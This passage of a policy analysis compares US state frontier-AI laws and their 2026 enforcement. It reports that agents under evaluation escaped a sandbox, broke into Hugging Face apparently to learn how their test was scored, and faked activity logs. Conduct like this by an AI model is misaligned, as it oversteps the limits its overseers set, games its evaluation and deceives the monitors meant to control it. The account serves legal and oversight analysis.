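| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Always reportable | Only if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| A model first crosses one of the developer's own danger thresholds | Reportable | Not reportable |

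If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would have to report the theft to California only if someone died or was hurt as a result. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours whether or not anyone was hurt. The second kind of event involves a disaster on the scale of the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which officials would probably learn about without a report. The act does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

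Under SB 53, only deception by a model can trigger a report before anyone is harmed. In July 2026, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena examined whether that clause applied. They thought the agents might have used deception, although public accounts did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The break-in happened during an evaluation designed to measure hacking ability rather than to provoke deception. The most doubtful condition was increased catastrophic risk, since the attack injured nobody and cost little. They concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report it.

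An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. Later that month the evaluation group METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks much more like deceiving a developer's monitors than anything publicly known in July, so the argument now depends mostly on the last condition. The office still interprets the act narrowly, and told Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

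### What the bill lost between July and September

The biggest loss from SB 53 was its independent audit requirement, which the amendments of 5 September removed. In July the Assembly committee had compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, and Wiener had agreed to require yearly audits of whether large developers were following their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 because critics had pointed out that few qualified auditors existed.

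The committee wrote that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. The other main changes were these:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue line for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million.
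- Large developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, or their reasons for releasing a model.
- They no longer had to disclose whether they could shut down the models they controlled.
- The Attorney General lost the power to update by regulation which companies the bill covered. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, the Department of Technology makes recommendations to the Legislature instead.

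The July version also required a protocol to describe its subjects "in specific detail," a phrase missing from the final act. But the final act is stricter in one respect. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish their protocols, while the final act also requires them to "comply with" the protocols and lists failure to do so among the violations that carry a fine.

The trade groups still wanted a 60-day grace period for correcting violations and called a $1 million penalty excessive for "a possible paperwork error." The act has no grace period, but it ties the size of the penalty to the severity of the violation.

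### Room for federal rules

In August 2025, while the bill was in the Assembly, OpenAI asked Newsom in a public letter to treat developers' commitments to the federal government or under EU rules as compliance with California's rules. It also warned about the costs of state regulation, writing, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI already had a testing agreement with CAISI. If California had fully agreed to the request, a voluntary arrangement that the company could leave might have replaced legal duties.

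The act grants a small part of this request. For incident reports only, a developer can choose to follow a federal standard that the Office of Emergency Services has designated. The standard can come from a law, a regulation or even a guidance document, and a developer that declares it will follow the standard may not have to report any incidents to California. European rules do not qualify, and the developer must still publish its framework and transparency reports.

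A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates California law. The office may designate a guidance document as that standard, so federal guidance that is voluntary everywhere else could become binding on a company that declares to California that it will follow it. But Congress has passed no frontier AI statute, so the office has had few federal standards to choose from.

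The act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, if a federal contract barred a company from disclosing a model's test results, the company might not have to publish them in its transparency report.

### Developers write their own standards

Critics argue that the act mostly holds developers to promises they chose themselves. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the result as "disclosure of intentions," without proof that a developer can carry them out or has done so. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom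 as saying the bill "does a little, not enough."

Supporters reply that a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once a developer publishes it under the act. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly for this reason. It also repeated its view that California could not wait for federal rules. It told the Assembly committee that it and other leading companies already published safety policies and system cards, but that competition might increasingly push them to publish less. If the law required everyone to publish, no company would be at a disadvantage for doing so. Anthropic also preferred disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

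The reply is much less convincing about weak promises than about broken ones. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that scores above 50 percent on a certain bioweapons test, and another promises only "appropriate safeguards" for models that do. Both then release a model that scores 60 percent, with modest safeguards. The danger is the same, but the state would have a clear case against the first company and a doubtful one against the second. Without SB 1047's duty of care, the company that makes the stricter promise takes on the greater legal risk.

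In an early complaint in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). The group could make the allegation only because OpenAI's framework specified when the company would apply those safeguards.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The ban helps somewhat because a company with a weak framework can't lawfully advertise it as a strong one, and customers, journalists and investors can compare the framework with others.

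The act also only partly addresses Anthropic's worry about companies cutting back. A developer may no longer drop its framework or rewrite it without disclosure, but it can still lower its standards if it publishes the change and a justification. The act sets no test for that justification.

### The first year

The act had only modest visible effects on what companies published in 2026. Large developers already had safety policies, and the act lets them use their existing system cards, so they would probably have published much of this material anyway. The gain should be greatest among companies that had published less. Legislators wrote in the act that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

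Outsiders know even less about the confidential reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for submitting incident reports and internal-use summaries, but does not list how many the office has received. Starting in January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of incidents, anonymized and aggregated. If it keeps to its narrow interpretation, the first summary may contain very little.

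*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the act as a way to gather evidence. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed, so it makes sense to start by requiring information. This is a reasonable case for a first law. But the act gathers little evidence about the incidents that most alarmed people in 2026, and the paper itself concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

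A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated." But the yearly review of the law's definitions does not cover the term "critical safety incident," and broadening that definition would take a new law.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements. The head of one AI company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules were necessary but might also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had made much the same point about costs in a 2025 letter.

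In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had recently signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813, which creates a class of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a register of auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

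The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, were that the state should set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies, and should require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These powers would go beyond SB 1047 in several respects. They need legislation, and a bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to speed it up.

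## New York, Illinois and the other state bills

New York and Illinois have joined California in enacting laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. Both laws take most of their text from California's SB 53. Neither places duties on developers before January 2027, so as of early December 2026, SB 53 was the only one of the three that developers had to follow.

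### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out much stricter. It was sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, whom AI industry donors later spent money to defeat. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It barred them from releasing a model if that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

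The June text also covered some much cheaper models made by distillation, which means using a frontier model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The smaller model was covered if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators probably had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a low-cost Chinese model released that January. The state's Attorney General could have sought a court order and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

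Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity." She signed the replacement text on 27 March 2026. It closely follows SB 53, drops the original ban on unreasonably risky releases, and cuts the maximum fines by 90 percent.

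The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's thresholds for frontier models and large developers, and applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It fines large developers for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of their own safety frameworks. A developer that met these requirements would not be liable under the act for a disaster, though it might be under other laws. This is narrower than the liability reported in Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025), which covered cyberattacks and other destructive events that developers' systems enable.

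New York's most important addition is a regulator. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance supervisor, and lets it write rules. The office may consider requiring more reports or publications, including on what happened after an incident. New York may therefore be able to tighten its disclosure rules without passing another law, whereas California's officials can only recommend changes to their legislature.

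Large developers will pay for the office in proportionate shares, a charge found in neither SB 53 nor earlier versions of the New York bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They must also file a statement every two years with their major owners and contact details. Operating without a current statement can cost $1,000 a day.

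New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline is a limited improvement because New York copied California's narrow definition of an incident. The bill's June 2025 text would have covered stolen weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting without a user's request, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. That definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which California officials judged not reportable under SB 53.

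### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois legislature had finished work on SB 315 by 29 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, which describes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Dougherty (2026) reported in Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimated Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40 percent of the American AI market.

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about liability, auditing standards and the effects on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047 two years earlier. The House sponsor of the Illinois bill, Daniel Didech, preferred a federal approach but said states "have had no choice but to step in," as quoted in IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish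 line*.

Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. SB 315 requires similar documents but offers no such shield and leaves duties under other laws intact.

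The main new requirement in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is an audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees the company's published documents in unredacted form and any other material it reasonably needs. It reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

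The Illinois act requires an auditor to check whether a company has met the act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether the framework is any good, so a company that promised very little could pass easily. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) likewise describes the audits as confirming companies' compliance "with their own standards." The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* describes them as inspections of AI systems, which is more than the act requires.

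Still, an auditor could discover that a company never ran a test it had promised, which outsiders can rarely do under SB 53. State officials may learn less than the auditor does, because the act lets the company redact the copy it gives them.

The Illinois act takes effect in stages. Large developers must file ownership statements from January 2027 and renew them every year. They do not have to publish a framework under the act until 1 January 2028, the day the first audits can begin. An auditor starting then would have little to examine unless the developer had already published a framework for California or New York.

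Davis Wright Tremaine also counts stronger whistleblower protection among the Illinois additions, citing an internal channel for employees to raise concerns anonymously. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that California requires such a channel too. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

### Bills in other states

States had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), but that count exaggerates how much states do about catastrophic risk. Fourteen of the laws regulate companion chatbots, and others restrict intimate deepfakes or health insurers' use of AI. These laws, like laws against algorithmic discrimination, deal with particular uses of AI that mostly harm people one at a time. They can apply to companies that have never trained a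 frontier model, so they are not evidence that states have become the source of catastrophic-risk rules.

A narrower count comes from the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. On 3 March 2026 the tracker listed 13 active measures in ten states with provisions specifically for frontier, foundation or general-purpose models, counting companion bills once. Four were in Illinois. Some of the 13 were broad AI bills that only partly concerned such models, and SB 315 was not yet on the list.

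Apart from the three full statutes, two states have enacted smaller measures. Connecticut adopted whistleblower protections for employees of frontier developers but did not require the developers to assess risks, report incidents or hire auditors, Brennen found. Virginia ordered a study of independent organizations that would verify AI companies' safety. An earlier version of that bill would have set up a licensing system for these organizations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

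The most important pending bill is in Massachusetts, where the Senate voted on 24 July 2026 to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The tests would take place every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. This demands more than the Illinois audit, since the evaluators would assess the dangers of the models themselves. The bill has also divided the companies. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, called the proposal the most stringent of any state's.

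The Massachusetts provision is part of a much larger economic development bill. The House version, which passed 148–2, has no frontier provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July, and it will fail unless both chambers pass a common text by 5 January 2027, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026).

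Michigan's HB 4668 would also require audits, but CSIS judged in June that it was not close to approval. California may strengthen its own law. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported in December on the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and more of the development process.

Legislators in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, all Republican-led states, introduced bills that went beyond California's text, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. None had become law by July, when most legislatures had finished for the year. All the full frontier statutes so far come from states that Democrats control.

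### Have only modest bills succeeded?

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's rules and with voluntary commitments. It found that the most demanding state proposals had made little progress, while modest ones that matched companies' existing practices had become law. For example, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and none of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both lost their mandatory audits as they advanced.

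The pattern is real, but "failed to gain traction" doesn't quite describe the two strongest bills, SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, since both passed their legislatures. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Governor Hochul insisted on a rewrite of the RAISE Act. State legislators have been willing to ban unreasonably risky releases, so a different governor might have signed a very different law.

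Modest requirements don't guarantee that a bill will pass, either. A separate Massachusetts bill, S 2630, reproduces California's text, according to IAPP, but has not become law, while the state's much stricter evaluation requirement has passed the state Senate. Illinois enacted compulsory audits less than a year after California dropped them. CSIS's analysis ends in June 2026, before the Massachusetts vote and OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, and most proposals since then have been more demanding.

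### Is there a patchwork?

Companies often object that state laws create a patchwork of conflicting rules, and Levi and colleagues write that the Illinois act adds to "an emerging patchwork." The texts mostly support the opposite view, which Crowell & Moring took, that the three statutes amount to a national framework:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
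| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Main documents | Safety framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries | Same, plus an ownership statement every two years | Same, plus a yearly ownership statement |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
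| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

CSIS lists a 15-day incident deadline for Illinois, but the enacted text gives 72 hours.

One set of core documents could serve all three states. The frameworks must cover the same ten subjects, and the transparency reports must contain the same basic facts and risk summaries. The four kinds of critical safety incident are also the same, so a developer that reported to every state within 72 hours would meet California's longer deadline.

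A company covered by all three states' rules would have to draft its documents to the strictest wording. New York requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while Illinois and California require one that describes how the company "approaches" it. A vague framework might therefore satisfy California but not New York. Illinois also requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which an ordinary system card might not provide.

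Other duties differ by state and need separate work. A company must file ownership statements and pay fees in New York and Illinois but not California, and only Illinois will require an audit. California and New York would accept an approved federal standard in place of their incident-reporting rules, although New York would still want copies of the reports. Illinois would accept such a standard in place of any part of its act that the standard covers, but only if the standard required comparable independent audits. A single false statement about catastrophic risk could cost a large developer up to $1 million in each state for a first violation, or $3 million in total.

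The companies that bear most of these burdens can manage them. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, since developers often keep their training computation secret, but only a few very large firms build such models. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from Engine, a group that represents startups, warns that a template designed for those firms also affects the small companies that build on their models. Any such effect would be mostly indirect, because a startup that only uses another company's model has no obligations under these laws.

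A company could not comply with the Massachusetts proposal just by sending the state a document it has already written, because the proposal would require outside testing three times a year. Differences between states could also grow without any new statute. From January 2027, New York's office can write its own rules and decide what counts as a critical safety incident. If it interprets the term more broadly than California's Office of Emergency Services does, the same event could be reportable in New York but not in California, even though the two states' definitions are the same.

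## How state law was enforced in 2026

Of the three state frontier laws, only SB 53 was in force in 2026. As of early December, California had not publicly brought a case under it. The state sued OpenAI in November, but under consumer-protection and nuisance laws that long predate the AI industry.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's published safety framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without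 those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It argued that the safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, an ability it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

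The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have fixed any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that the company could prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes.

The dispute is therefore about the meaning of a passage that OpenAI itself wrote. SB 53's good-faith exemption does not cover failure to follow a framework, so an honest misreading might not excuse OpenAI. But the state would have to prove that the framework required the safeguards, and vague wording makes that harder.

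The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has announced no action over the model since.

### The July 2026 break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. To get an accurate result, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, which can take many steps without a person directing each one, and confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no internet access.

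The agents got out of the sandbox and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets, because it might have held the test answers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, concluded in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

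Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. The damage was small. The intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement quoted by Xinhua. But by its own account, OpenAI did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own agents had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity that month. The outside investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They had also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, so their report contained little about what it knew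 and when.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The July break-in compares with SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident as follows:

| Reportable event | The July break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury | No known access to weights, and no injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
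| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model's deception of its developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception.

The remaining condition is increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the incident met it, partly because most improvements in AI raise risk somewhat. But the condition concerns the risk an incident demonstrates, which may be much greater than the damage it caused. If hundreds of agents can attack a company for days without their developer noticing, a more harmful attack looks more likely than before. The Office of Emergency Services nevertheless judged that the incident fell below the threshold, and it has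 not announced a different judgment since METR reported that the agents had faked activity logs.

OpenAI is not known to have filed a report under SB 53, and under the office's interpretation it did not have to. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities. Outsiders cannot check whether those authorities included the Office of Emergency Services, because incident reports are confidential under the act. OpenAI may also have mentioned the models in its summaries of risk from internal use, which are also confidential.

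A report might not have told the state much anyway, because it can be very short. Arnold and Llerena listed what officials would need to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether earlier incidents had given a warning, and how long OpenAI took to notice the breach. They recommended giving the authorities the power to investigate these questions.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He may be right about reporting. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted without a user's request, but only if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could therefore have made much the same argument. A penalty would have been less likely, because the bill allowed one only after serious harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

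### California's suit against OpenAI

In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the break-in. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

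The suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither the caption of the complaint, published by the California Attorney General's Office, nor the state's opening summary of its case mentions SB 53.

California alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state also alleges that the testing was dangerous. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," arguing that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and tested them in a flawed environment. It says that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources.

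OpenAI allegedly admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. That would mean the investigation uncovered more than 50 that the public had not heard about, none of which is known to have led to a report under SB 53. The total is a poor measure of how serious the incidents were, because a brief escape that harmed nobody might count the same as the attack on Hugging Face.

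The state says it cannot judge this because OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. California alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts," and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. If the suit goes ahead, the state will be able to demand documents and sworn testimony, and a judge will settle disputes over what OpenAI may withhold.

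OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. He said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published since July and the safeguards it had strengthened. The point about other labs may help against the nuisance claim if it shows that even careful companies have trouble containing their agents, but it does little to answer the deception charge, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own testing. No ruling was known by early December.

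California is seeking a court order, the return of money, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for one violation. Counting each misleading statement separately could produce a far larger total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a similar false-advertising law, based on more than 200,000 deceptive communications about pelvic implants.

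The state may have chosen older laws because of SB 53's limits. The act's ban on misleading statements is narrower than the bans in those laws, and a company can't easily violate a vaguely worded framework. SB 53's main remedy is a fine, whereas the state wants OpenAI to change how it operates. The state can combine the two approaches, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

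A state can use general law this way without a frontier AI statute. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, before the break-in, over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. Its claims include deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that minors have become addicted to the chatbot. The case is mostly about harm to individual users rather than catastrophic risk, but it relies on the same kinds of law as California's.

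### The advocacy groups' suit

Four days before California sued, four advocacy groups asked the same court to stop five companies from developing more advanced models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

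Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* bases much of its case on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups argue that companies that believe this and cannot reliably control their systems have no realistic plan to protect the public. They also cite incidents other than the Hugging Face attack, including a false report to the Philadelphia police.

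A private claim of this kind is much harder to win than the Attorney General's. Bonta can sue on the public's behalf without showing that his office lost anything, but private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have suffered an injury and lost money or property. In 2023, the California Supreme Court made this requirement easier for organizations to meet. It ruled that staff time diverted to counter a threat to a group's mission can count, provided it was not spent on the lawsuit itself. The companies will probably still argue that some of these groups would have done this AI advocacy anyway.

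The groups also have fewer legal powers than the state. They cannot collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, sue for SB 53's fines, or issue investigative subpoenas before filing. They are asking only for a court order, but a far more drastic one than California wants. The state's case is about how one company tests its models, while the groups want a judge to decide whether five companies may continue developing theirs.

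### What federal bodies did

The federal response to the break-in was slower and less public. Duball wrote in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* on 2 October that the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. The commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so it would rely on much the same kind of law as California. It has not announced a case over the incident. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI "to little avail," according to Mission Local.

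Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign government had deliberately attacked Hugging Face in the same way, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Prosecuting OpenAI would be harder, because the law generally requires someone to have intended the unauthorized access, and nobody appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic in June over a way around its safeguards, but it is not known to have taken similar action against OpenAI.

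The administration relied mainly on its classified framework, which covers models nearing release, and on the safety pact that Trump requested in September. On 4 September, state legislators Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois also called on AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). All three had sponsored their states' frontier laws, but none of those laws yet required companies to do what the legislators were asking.

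### Does general law bind more tightly?

California's experience in 2026 suggests that older, general laws may constrain developers more than SB 53 does. Under SB 53, a developer largely chooses its own precautions and doesn't have to report most incidents until someone is hurt. A court hearing a nuisance claim can consider whether the precautions were good enough, issue an order before a disaster happens, and hold a company that disobeys in contempt. But California has won nothing yet, and OpenAI may persuade a judge that a test that injured nobody was not a public nuisance.

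The main objection is that courts are bad at making technical rules. A judge in San Francisco might have to decide how isolated a test environment must be, or how many monitoring alerts a person should check, without a government standard to work from. The order would bind only OpenAI, so other developers would have to guess what it meant for them. It might also be obsolete by the time it was issued. California's best-known modern nuisance case, over lead paint, began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019.

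This is a serious problem for the advocacy groups, because California courts sometimes decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to make complex economic policy. It matters less for the state's deception claim, which a judge can decide mainly by comparing what OpenAI said about its monitoring with what it did. If the statements were false, the judge can order the company to stop making them without designing a test environment. A settlement could also include technical details that OpenAI and the state had worked out with experts, and a judge could then make it enforceable.

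SB 53 could make such cases easier to bring because it requires companies to publish frameworks, which give the Attorney General more statements to compare with their conduct. But these suits would also add to the legal risk of making specific promises.

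## European Union duties on American developers

OpenAI is not known to have reported the July 2026 break-in to California, and state officials concluded that SB 53 did not require it to. The company reported the incident to the European Union, whose AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce those duties. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), this made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator." The EU's rules cover more models than any American state law and allow much larger fines, but the Commission is not known to have fined a developer under them. Lawyers disagree about whether the rules apply to a model that is still in testing.

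### How the Act reaches an American company

These rules apply to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. The Act covers a San Francisco company that sells a Paris business access to its model, even if the company trained the model in Texas. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

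The Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office. The office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open models from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk."

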